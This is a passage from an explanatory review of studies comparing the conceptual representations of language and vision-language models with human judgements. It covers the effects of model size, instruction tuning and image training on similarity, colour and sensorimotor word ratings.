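Studdiford and colleagues first compared the scores with each factor separately, then fitted a joint regression that predicts a model's score from all the factors together. Each coefficient estimates the effect of changing one factor while the others stay the same. The regression also gives each model family, such as Llama or Qwen, its own baseline.

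| Factor | Alone | In the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher scores | 0.13 |
| Width of the dense layers | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the embedding | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Context length | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | not significant |
| Number of layers | r = 0.41 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | not significant |
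| Image training | no effect (t = 0.34) | −0.102 |

Width is the length of the lists of numbers that a layer works with, and context length is how much text a model can take in at once. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that each separately determine how much words draw on one another. Instruction tuning and image training are yes-or-no factors, so their coefficients mean that, other things being equal, a tuned model scores about 0.13 higher and an image-trained one about 0.10 lower. The remaining coefficients presumably give the change in score for an increase of one standard deviation.

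On its own, the number of parameters accounts for about 20% of the variation in scores (0.45 squared). A model's parameter count depends mostly on how many layers it has and how wide they are, so the main way to add parameters without changing the width is to add layers. The joint regression therefore suggests that extra width is more useful than extra depth, rather than that size doesn't matter. Developers who enlarge a model usually make it wider too, so they could still expect a better match with people, even though the paper's abstract says that size has "limited bearing" on that match.

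The gain from added size seems to depend on where a model starts. The four sizes of Google's instruction-tuned Flan-T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.111, 0.199, 0.265 and 0.302 in order of size. The gains are much smaller among newer tuned models. Doubling Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score only from 0.459 to 0.492.

### From no effect to a negative one

Image training made no difference when tested alone but had a negative coefficient in the joint regression. To see how this can happen, suppose that four text-only models with short contexts score 0.20 and four with long contexts score 0.40, for an average of 0.30. Two image-trained models both have long contexts and score 0.30. Comparing the averages shows no effect of image training. But among the models with long contexts, the image-trained ones score 0.10 lower, so a joint regression would give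 image training a negative coefficient.

That would be the true effect of images only if a long context would have helped the image-trained models as much as it helped the others. Perhaps the long-context text-only models did better because their developers had also tuned them more thoroughly. If the image-trained models had not received the same tuning, the missing 0.10 would have nothing to do with images. This is a realistic concern because a one-line question about a lion and a banjo doesn't require a long context. Studdiford and colleagues also suggest that the link with context length may come from the tuning that goes with it.

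The result for attention heads is another reason for caution. More heads went with higher scores when considered alone but lower scores in the joint regression. The regression result doesn't show that removing heads from a model would make its concepts more human-like. The researchers checked that the factors weren't too strongly correlated for the regression to work, but that check can't reveal relevant differences they didn't measure.

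### The image-trained models in the set

Only seven of the 75 models in the published ranking appear to have had image training: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision and six versions of Google's Gemma 3. Because the regression gives each model family its own baseline, the estimate for image training depends heavily on how these seven compare with text-only models in the same families.

For Gemma, the comparison is mostly between Gemma 3 and Gemma 2, the text-only generation before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes many other changes between the two, including a longer context, more multilingual text, a different way of splitting text into pieces and a new tuning method. A general harm from images also wouldn't explain the pattern in the scores.

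| Model | Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (text-only) | 2 billion | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 2 (text-only) | 9 billion | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 2 (text-only) | 27 billion | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 (image-trained) | 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 (image-trained) | 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 (image-trained) | 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |

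At 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 does far worse than Gemma 2 before tuning and slightly better afterward. If images had made its concepts less human-like, tuning would have had to reverse that effect completely. It seems more likely that the untuned Gemma 3 models were bad at answering the question. Text-only models can have the same problem, since Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored just 0.104 before tuning. The low scores of the untuned Gemma 3 models probably explain a good part of the negative coefficient.

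The table also shows that size mattered little within Gemma 3. The largest model had almost seven times as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter one, and Google DeepMind trained it on 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, plus image data) instead of 4 trillion. After tuning, it scored only 0.022 higher.

Two Phi models are closer to a matched pair. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft built Phi-3.5-vision from the text-only Phi-3.5-mini by adding an image encoder and training the result on images and text. The vision model scored 0.400 and the text-only model 0.457. However, Phi-3.5-vision had its own tuning, and tuning alone can shift a score by more than this 0.057 gap. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open text-only model, fell from 0.357 to 0.241 in its last stage of tuning.

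The joint result for image training is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The coefficient is −0.102 with a standard error of 0.052, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to just below zero. Studdiford and colleagues write that current image training "may actually limit rather than improve" the match with people, but they also list the small number of image-trained models as a limitation and stress that their evidence is correlational.

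The researchers repeated the analysis many times on random sets of 50 models and got similar results, so the findings don't depend on a few particular models. However, this repetition can't make up for having so few kinds of image-trained model. They also repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Instruction tuning again had a clear positive effect (0.235), but they do not list image training among the effects that held for both sets of words.

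### Better concepts or better answers

Instruction tuning has much stronger support. Some developers release their models at several stages of tuning, which allows a more direct comparison. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.299 before tuning, 0.392 after training on example answers, 0.406 after training on which of two answers people prefer, and 0.414 after training on problems with checkable solutions. The smaller OLMo's score dropped late in tuning, so more tuning doesn't always help.

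It is less clear what the tuning improves, since a model that has human-like concepts but misunderstands the question also scores low. In the 77-model study, tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score from 0.178 to 0.440. Linhardt and colleagues, who also read activations directly, tested some of the same models and found that this one's activations agreed with the human majority on 77% of choices before tuning and 82% after. The two tests use different words and measures, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the untuned model evidently represented similarity much better than its answers suggest.

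Scores in the 77-model study also correlated at 0.68 with IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit instructions. The correlation was a little higher for tests of broad knowledge and reasoning (0.71 and 0.74), so following instructions is probably only part of what a good score requires. Larger models are generally better at both following instructions and these broader tests, so instruction following is probably also only part of why scores correlate with size.

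FastText, a set of static word vectors, is a useful check because its vectors can be compared directly, so the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets a question. Its match with people was notably high given that it is much smaller than any of the language models. But Procrustes R² gives most weight to large distances, so FastText may have scored well mainly because its vectors place foods far from vehicles. If so, a high R² is weak evidence that a model's concepts resemble people's in detail.

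Studdiford and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, expecting it to show roughly how closely a model could match people's similarity judgements. It scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but several open models with much lower scores on those tasks matched people's judgements better. General ability seems to improve the match only up to a point.

### What each study showed its models

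These results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, but their vision-language models were given photographs during the test. The 77-model study gave every model words instead, so image training could help only if it had changed how the models represented those words.

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested the same vision-language models with and without a picture in the prompt. The models rated 2,082 words from 1 to 5 for how concrete they are, and the instructions asked about the word, not the picture. The table shows the typical error compared with human ratings (root mean square error, so lower is better) for Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version.

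| Model and picture | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no picture | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no picture | 0.765 | 1.136 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, blank white picture | 0.803 | 1.277 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, photograph for another word | 0.924 | 1.375 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, photograph for the word | 1.069 | 0.821 |

When neither model had a picture, the text-only model's ratings were closer to people's, especially on concrete words, where image training ought to help most. Adding a suitable photograph removed most of that gap but made the ratings of abstract words much worse. Both changes can be explained by the models' tendency to rate any word as more concrete when it came with a photograph that seemed to fit, so the improvement on concrete words may not mean that the model understood them better. In a similar test on 500 words, photographs did not worsen people's ratings in this way.

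*Aligned Machine* (2026) reports a result in the same direction for embedding models, which turn an input into a single list of numbers. Text-only models agreed with human comparisons 57% to 69% of the time, and multimodal models 52% to 57%. But the paper suggests that matching people may be harder in multimodal settings, which would not mean that image training makes a model's concepts worse.

Among the studies that favour image training, Roy and colleagues' used prompts without pictures, but its Llama pairs may share the same language weights. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in two of its three main pairs, where image training had updated the whole language model. None of the models had instruction tuning, and all read the same sentences without pictures. Image training changed how the models represented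 the sentences. Similarity tables from Qwen2 and its vision-language version correlated at 0.90, and those from the DeepSeek pair at 0.81. A correlation of 1 would mean no change, and two unrelated models correlated at 0.57.

The change didn't make the models better overall at predicting readers' brain activity, but in both pairs the vision-language model did relatively better on sentences whose words people experience more strongly through sight. The effect was small. A sentence's visual strength explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between sentences. The 77-model study could easily have missed such a benefit because it gave each model one score for 128 assorted objects, and that score depends mostly on separating broad categories. A test confined to a visual property such as colour would be more likely to detect it.

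## Colour and other visual qualities

If training on images makes a model's concepts more human-like, colour is a likely place to see it, because writers can name a colour but can't show it. Researchers also have a good idea of how human colour perception is organised, so they know roughly what a model should match.

The usual standard is CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours approximates how different they look. If a lemon is at (90, 0, 80), a banana at (85, 5, 70) and a blue plate at (30, 20, −60), the lemon is about 12 from the banana and 154 from the plate. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 as the smallest difference people notice under controlled conditions.

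A model can be human-like about colour in several ways. It may know how colours relate to one another, such as that orange is closer to red than to blue. It may know what colour a carrot usually is. Or it may consider colour when judging how alike two things are, without being told to. GPT-3.5's odd-one-out choices showed that a model can have the knowledge without using it, so a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

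### Colour words in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-only models' representations of colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They placed each name in CIELAB by averaging the positions of the samples people had used it for. To get a model's representation of a name, they put it into 366 simple sentences, such as one describing a skirt as red, and averaged the activations.

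They then converted each CIELAB distance d into a similarity, exp(−0.001 × d²), and compared the two spaces using representational similarity analysis. By this formula, the lemon and the banana have a similarity of 0.86, and the lemon and the plate practically zero. The conversion reflects the idea that beyond a certain distance, moving two colours further apart doesn't make them look any more different.

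They also trained a regression to predict a sample's CIELAB coordinates from the representations of the names people gave it. As a control, they shuffled the colours and subtracted the variation the regression could still explain. The table shows both scores for the best layer of each BERT model, and for two simpler methods that have no layers.

| Source of the representations | Rank correlation with CIELAB | Variation explained, minus control |
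|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| FastText (static word vectors) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-small | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| BERT-medium | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| BERT-base | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Larger BERT models generally did better, which Abdou and colleagues present as an advantage of size. But the largest, BERT-large, only equalled FastText on the first measure, and its lead on the second is small. A rank correlation of 0.24 is also low. It means that BERT-large and CIELAB would rank two pairs of colour words in the same order of similarity roughly 62% of the time.

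The regression did much better because it could pick out the parts of a representation that relate to colour. The distance between "red" and "pink" also depends on what else a model represents about the word "red", such as its grammar or its political uses. Between 30 and 40 dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variation in the coordinates. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well than those used to describe many different things.

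Abdou and colleagues also tested VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models trained on images or video as well as text, and found no major difference. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

Five years later, Loyola and colleagues tested newer text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on longer descriptions, such as "dark green" and "shark skin", in several languages. They used centred kernel alignment, which, like representational similarity analysis, compares two tables of similarities, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Most of the models' scores on everyday and creative descriptions peaked at around 0.2 and fell by about 80% by the final layer. They conclude that text-only models learn how languages name colours but not how people perceive them.

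In the paper's detailed results for English, the peak for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 comes at the stored word embeddings, before any layer has run, although the abstract places it in the intermediate layers. At that point, the representation of "dark green" is the average of the numbers stored for "dark" and "green", so it resembles "light green" partly because the two descriptions share a word. This may explain why descriptions containing a basic colour word such as "green" scored about four times as high as those without one. If so, even the modest peak overstates how well the models arrange colours.

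The fall towards the output counts less against the models than it seems to, because the last layers prepare the next word, which after "dark green" might be "jacket" or "leaves". To do that well, a model has to represent more than the colour. Simple classifiers trained on early activations could tell warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, so those activations did contain colour information, although words like "red" and "blue" make this an easy test. Loyola and colleagues don't give a human score on the same measure, and their scores change with the number of descriptions compared, so it is hard to say how far below people a score of 0.2 is.

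The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, a text-only model contains usable information about colour, but its overall arrangement of colour words only loosely follows CIELAB.

Loyola and colleagues' data also allow a small comparison of model sizes. In equal-sized samples, Gemma 2's match to CIELAB peaked at about 0.26 with 2 billion parameters and 0.25 with 9 billion. The larger model kept more of that match at the final layer, scoring 0.17 against 0.09. The study included one vision-language model, PaliGemma2, which Google built on Gemma 2, but its tables of exact CIELAB scores omit that model. On a measure of how similarly each model arranges colours described in different languages, PaliGemma2 scored 0.34 at the final layer and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.30. This slight advantage in consistency doesn't show that either model's arrangement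 is closer to human perception.

### Matching colours without their labels

CIELAB only approximates what people see. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) instead used people's own ratings of how different pairs of 93 colours look. The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, following a prompt from Marjieh and colleagues' study of six kinds of sensory judgement.

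An ordinary correlation requires matching red in one table with red in the other beforehand. Kawakita and colleagues wanted to know whether they could match the colours using only the pattern of distances. This is like using a labelled road-distance chart to restore the town names missing from another chart of the same towns.

Suppose people rate red and orange as 0.2 apart, red and blue as 0.9, and orange and blue as 1.0. A model's chart has three unnamed colours, with A and B 0.3 apart, A and C 0.8, and B and C 1.0. If A is red, B is orange and C is blue, the two sets of distances differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Squaring these differences and adding them gives a mismatch of 0.02. Swapping red and orange gives 0.06, and swapping orange and blue gives 0.72, so the first matching is the best of the three.

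With 93 colours there are far too many matchings to try one by one. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, therefore starts with partial matches and gradually adjusts them to reduce

mismatch = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D′ are the two tables of differences, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly colour i in the first table is matched with colour k in the second. The sum runs over every combination of two colours from each table. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 500 times from random starting points with different settings, and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. Only then did they look at the labels and count how many colours had found their counterparts. Guessing would get about 1% right.

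| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's result is striking and seems specific to typical colour vision, since only 1.1% of its colours matched those of the colour-blind group. But the method exaggerates small differences. CIELAB's correlation with human ratings is close to GPT-4's, yet almost none of its colours match. In the example above, the correct matching beat the red-orange swap by only 0.04, so a little distortion would have reversed the result. A high matching rate is strong evidence that two colour spaces are alike, but spaces with a low rate may still have much in common. The table therefore isn't good evidence that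 GPT-3.5 has more human-like colours than colour-blind people do.

The models were given hex codes such as FF0000, which specify how much red, green and blue to mix, so they received something close to the colour's coordinates. They can't simply have calculated distances from those amounts, because the RGB table does far worse than GPT-4. But the experiment only shows that GPT-4 can relate exact colour specifications to human perception, not that it arranges the words "crimson" and "scarlet" as people do.

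It also can't show whether image training was responsible, for the same reasons as the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Kawakita and colleagues mention both scale and image training as possible influences. When they gave a version of GPT-4 patches of colour instead of codes, the match was slightly worse, so GPT-4's human-like answers evidently didn't depend on being shown the colours during the test.

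### The colours of things

Hex codes also give text-only models a way to learn what colour things are. A web page's code may specify an exact yellow a few lines from the word "lemon". *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) suggests that a model can learn colour associations from many such pairings, even for concepts like love that have no visible colour.

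GPT-4 was asked to rate how strongly it associated each of 70 concepts with each of 71 colours, again specified by hex code. Across the colours, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. Asking ten times and averaging the answers raised GPT-4's correlation only to 0.69. For five fruits, GPT-4 did about as well as an earlier method that extracts colours from photographs, with both averaging roughly 0.8.

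Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 came close to the human limit for "lion" but fell well short for "boat", a concrete object that comes in many colours. Its ratings were most human-like for concepts that people associate strongly with a few colours. Once Mukherjee and colleagues allowed for this, whether a concept was concrete or abstract made no reliable difference.

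Vision-language models, at least the simplest ones, have more difficulty with abstract words. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used a board game in which players match words to colours. They asked 325 people, most of them young Spanish speakers, to choose from 480 colours for 100 words. They then gave 162 CLIP-type models the same words and colours, and selected the colours whose representations were most similar to each word's.

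The models' colour choices came close to people's for foods and plants. The models also partly reproduced people's tendency to remember an idealised version of an object's colour. But they did badly on abstract and subjective words and on references to popular culture, and often defaulted to the same blue. Some human answers depend on things a photograph wouldn't show. For example, Spanish speakers mostly chose yellow for "tractor", apparently because of a well-known song, although real tractors are more often red or green.

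CLIP learned only from captioned pictures, which probably explains much of its trouble with abstract words, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about love and sadness. The two studies used different words and measures, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the earlier finding that pictures can distort a model's judgements of abstract words. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found that carefully filtered training data did more to prevent serious errors than larger unfiltered collections did, so careful selection seems to help this kind of colour knowledge more than additional data does.

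### What captions do to colour

Training on images doesn't guarantee human-like colour perception, even when the model is shown the colours. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) reports that colour similarities in leading vision networks differed strikingly from those in people. More recent work separates the effect of training on images from the effect of training on the accompanying language.

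In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven image encoders, some trained with captions and some without. Their human standard came from a survey of 2,496 people and let a colour belong partly to several categories, so a dark red could also be somewhat black. They showed each encoder 330 colours, as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and correlated its similarities between colours with the human ones.

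The best encoders were masked autoencoders, which learn without language by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They scored about 0.67 on the spheres, and no other encoder scored above 0.58. Their lead grew when Igali and Shamoi removed the part of the match that CIELAB distances could explain. Restoring a missing patch requires getting its colour right, whereas pictures can often be matched with captions without using the exact shade.

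Size didn't help much either. Four kinds of encoder had a smaller and a larger version, and in three of them the larger version scored lower. The versions sometimes differed in other ways, and some of the gaps were small, so this isn't good evidence that increasing size lowers scores.

Captions changed what the encoders represented about colour in ordinary photographs. Igali and Shamoi trained simple classifiers to identify the colours of the main object and the background from each encoder's output. For encoders trained with language, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For masked autoencoders, it was about the same for both. A caption is more likely to mention a red car than a grey road, so training on captions encourages a network to associate colours with objects. That may make it worse at judging plain colours but better at learning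 that lemons are yellow, which seems more useful for a concept of a lemon.

Results also depend on which human judgements are used, since an encoder can apparently match people well on how similar two colours look and less well on how they divide colours into categories, or the reverse. Igali and Shamoi describe a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP came closest to people's ratings of colour similarity.

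### Colour among other visual qualities

None of these tests shows how much weight a model gives colour when an object has other visible qualities too. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* is better suited to measuring this because it uses photographs of rocks that differ in lightness, grain, texture and shine as well as colour. The researchers asked vision-language models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of photographs, without telling them which qualities to consider.

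For each model, they arranged the rocks so that those it rated as more similar were closer together. They used eight dimensions, as earlier researchers had for people's ratings, then rotated and stretched the arrangement to fit the human dimensions as well as possible. For CLIP and the image classifier ResNet-50, they used distances between activations instead of ratings. The table shows how well four of the dimensions correlated with the human ones. The last column shows how well each arrangement predicted people's behaviour in a separate experiment on learning to sort rocks into ten geological categories.

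| Source of the arrangement | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red-green hue | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
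| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| People's similarity ratings | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 83.5% |

Most of the models did poorly on hue, even though they had the photographs. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.80 for hue, mentioned earlier, came from a ten-dimensional arrangement. With eight dimensions, it was only 0.32. An arrangement with fewer dimensions keeps what affects the ratings most, so hue apparently affected GPT-4o's ratings, but less than it affected people's. This resembles the missing "red" dimension in the odd-one-out task, except that here the model's ratings were already based on appearance.

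Giving hue more weight didn't make a model better at predicting how people sorted the rocks. Qwen2.5-VL matched people best on hue, but its arrangement of the rocks explained less of their sorting than GPT-4o's did. To make these predictions, the researchers assumed that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember from each category. Hue may not distinguish these ten kinds of rock very well.

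GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's sorting better than human similarity ratings did. The researchers attribute this to noise in the human ratings, because most pairs of rocks had only one or two. When they added five more visual qualities to the predictions and let the weights vary, GPT-4o's lead over the human ratings shrank to less than one percentage point.

Larger vision-language models generally came closer to people's judgements of how similar different kinds of rock are. Scale therefore seems to help with visual judgements once a model has learned to use images. The study can't compare this benefit with that of image training, because a text-only model can't process the photographs.

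## Ratings of how words are experienced through the senses and body

A text-only model can rate how strongly people experience a lemon through taste, even though it can't look at a photograph of one. Researchers can therefore ask models with and without image training the same rating questions and compare the answers with existing human norms. Xu and colleagues did this for 4,442 words and 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, which they call non-sensorimotor, came from the Glasgow Norms and included concreteness and imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind). The other eleven, which cover six senses and five parts of the body, came from the Lancaster norms.

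Xu and colleagues tested two text-only models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two newer models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When asked the original Lancaster questions, the models replied that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. The researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience", and the models then gave ratings.

This detail also matters for *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025), which kept the word "you" when testing eight models. People rate lemon at 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave it 0.01. Gemma 2 very likely contained some information connecting lemons with taste. It may have been answering about itself, in which case a rating near zero is reasonable.

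### Where the match with people falls

Xu and colleagues first used representational similarity analysis to compare each model's concept space with those of individual people, treating a word's ratings as its coordinates. The table shows the average correlations for each group of dimensions.

| Dimensions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average of PaLM and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
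| Sensory | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Motor | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

OpenAI's models did almost as well on the sensory dimensions as on the non-sensorimotor ones and much worse on the motor ones, while Google's did badly on both the sensory and motor dimensions. The paper describes a gradual decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor dimensions, but the drop comes in different places for the two companies.

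These correlations also don't allow for how much people agree with one another. A second analysis did, by calculating Cohen's d for each dimension:

d = (average human–human correlation − average model–human correlation) / standard deviation of the correlations

If two people's taste ratings correlate at 0.5 on average, a model's correlate with a person's at 0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.2, then d is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.5. A d of zero means that the model's ratings match a person's as closely as another person's do, and a negative d means that they match more closely. A negative d can occur because people's ratings contain personal quirks that a model's don't. All four models had a negative d for ratings of how pleasant and how exciting words are.

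By this measure, the models were no worse on actions than on the senses. GPT-3.5's published d values average 1.85 for the senses and 1.08 for actions. Gemini's average 3.85 and 1.91, and GPT-4's average about 0.1 for both. People may agree less about which words involve the torso or the legs, which would lower any model's correlation with their ratings. The evidence is stronger for a gap between non-sensorimotor and sensory dimensions than for a further drop from senses to actions, so these ratings alone are not enough to support explanations of why models know little about bodily action.

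Language models also have difficulty with some properties that the norms' sensory questions don't cover. Osaka University's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) reports that a language model closely matched people's ratings of concreteness but not of iconicity, or how much a word's sound resembles its meaning. Even for concreteness, the model consistently gave low ratings to prepositions and conjunctions, while people's ratings of these words varied widely.

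### Testing the case for images

GPT-4's ratings matched people's better than GPT-3.5's did on almost every dimension. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if image training was responsible, the gains should be largest on dimensions closely linked to vision. They measured each dimension's link to vision by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight, ignoring the correlation's sign. The link was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.02 for the torso and 0.01 for taste.

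They measured each gain as the difference between the two models' correlations with people's average ratings, after converting each correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This conversion makes an increase count for more when the correlation is already close to perfect. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation for sight rose from 0.27 to 0.76, a gain of 0.72 after conversion. The correlation for imageability rose from 0.26 to 0.91, a converted gain of 1.26, and the correlation for use of the legs rose from 0.38 to 0.58, a converted gain of 0.26.

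In a regression across the 18 dimensions, each dimension's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. In the earlier version, the researchers also used each of the other dimensions in place of sight as the point of reference. The pattern was strongest for sight and weakened or reversed for dimensions less related to it, so it is unlikely that just any dimension would have predicted the gains equally well.

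This still doesn't show that images caused the differences. The newer models also differed in size, tuning and training text, and both companies kept most of the details secret. Xu and colleagues say that isolating the effect of images was difficult and describe the analysis as a pilot. However well the 18 dimensions fit a line, they also come from only two comparisons between models.

GPT-3.5 may also have had the most room to improve on visual dimensions for reasons unrelated to images. Its concreteness ratings correlated with people's at 0.71, but its imageability ratings correlated at only 0.26, even though people tend to find concrete words easy to imagine. GPT-3.5 could evidently distinguish concrete words from abstract ones, so it may have misinterpreted the imageability question. If so, a model that followed instructions better could have made a large gain on this dimension without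 training on images.

The individual comparisons raise more doubts. The table gives d for some of the dimensions with the strongest and weakest links to vision.

| Dimension | Link to vision | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1 (by definition) | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Imageability | 0.69 | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Concreteness | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
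| Torso | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| Taste | 0.01 | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

GPT-4 almost closed the gap for taste, the dimension with the weakest link to vision. Of the 18 dimensions, taste had the largest fall in d between the two OpenAI models. The value of d depends on how much the correlations vary, so it can rank the gains differently from the regression. Even so, something other than learning what things look like must have helped GPT-4 a great deal with taste. Gemini also had image training, but its d for taste stayed near 5.

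Gemini's ratings were also less human-like than those of the text-only GPT-3.5 for all six senses, including sight. Any benefit from training on images was smaller than the effect of other differences between Google's and OpenAI's models.

In a later check, Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a large text-only model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed comparably to GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that language models struggle with the senses and actions. The result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's overall level on these ratings without image training.

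The link with vision was much weaker in the better-matched models that Wu and colleagues tested on natural reading, where it accounted for under 3% of the variation. This figure can't be compared directly with the 70% for OpenAI's models, because individual sentences are far noisier than averages over thousands of words.

### Size against image training

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) allow a better comparison of the two influences, because their 21 models include several families with more than one size. They asked each model how far it agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion", for 751 nouns and 14 properties, and correlated its answers with people's. The table shows these correlations for three families. "Sensory" is the average for five properties, such as colour and taste, and "motor" is a single question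 about moving oneself.

| Model | Image training | Sensory | Motor | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | no | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | no | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | no | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | yes | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | no | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | yes | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
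| Gemma 3, 4 billion | yes | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | yes | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The larger Llama model did far better than the smaller one on sensory ratings, without any image training. Image training is therefore not needed to explain a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The larger Gemma model made a similar gain over the smaller one even though both were trained on images, so image training alone was not enough to bring the smaller one to that level.

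In both Qwen pairs, the text-only model gave the more human-like sensory ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues call this comparison only suggestive because Alibaba may also have used different text and tuning for the two versions. Roy and colleagues found a slight advantage for image training on concreteness ratings, but the problems with their Llama comparison make this weak evidence against the Qwen result.

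Size didn't bring the same benefit for the motor question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the largest models in the study, scored only 0.12, while the smallest Gemma scored 0.49. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 0.76. The human ceiling was about 0.87, which is the correlation expected between the average ratings of two separate groups of people.

Conde and colleagues likewise found that three models trained on images (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 Vision) were no better than the rest at rating how strongly people experience words through sight. Llama 3.2 Vision shares its language weights with a text-only model, so no improvement would be expected from it anyway.

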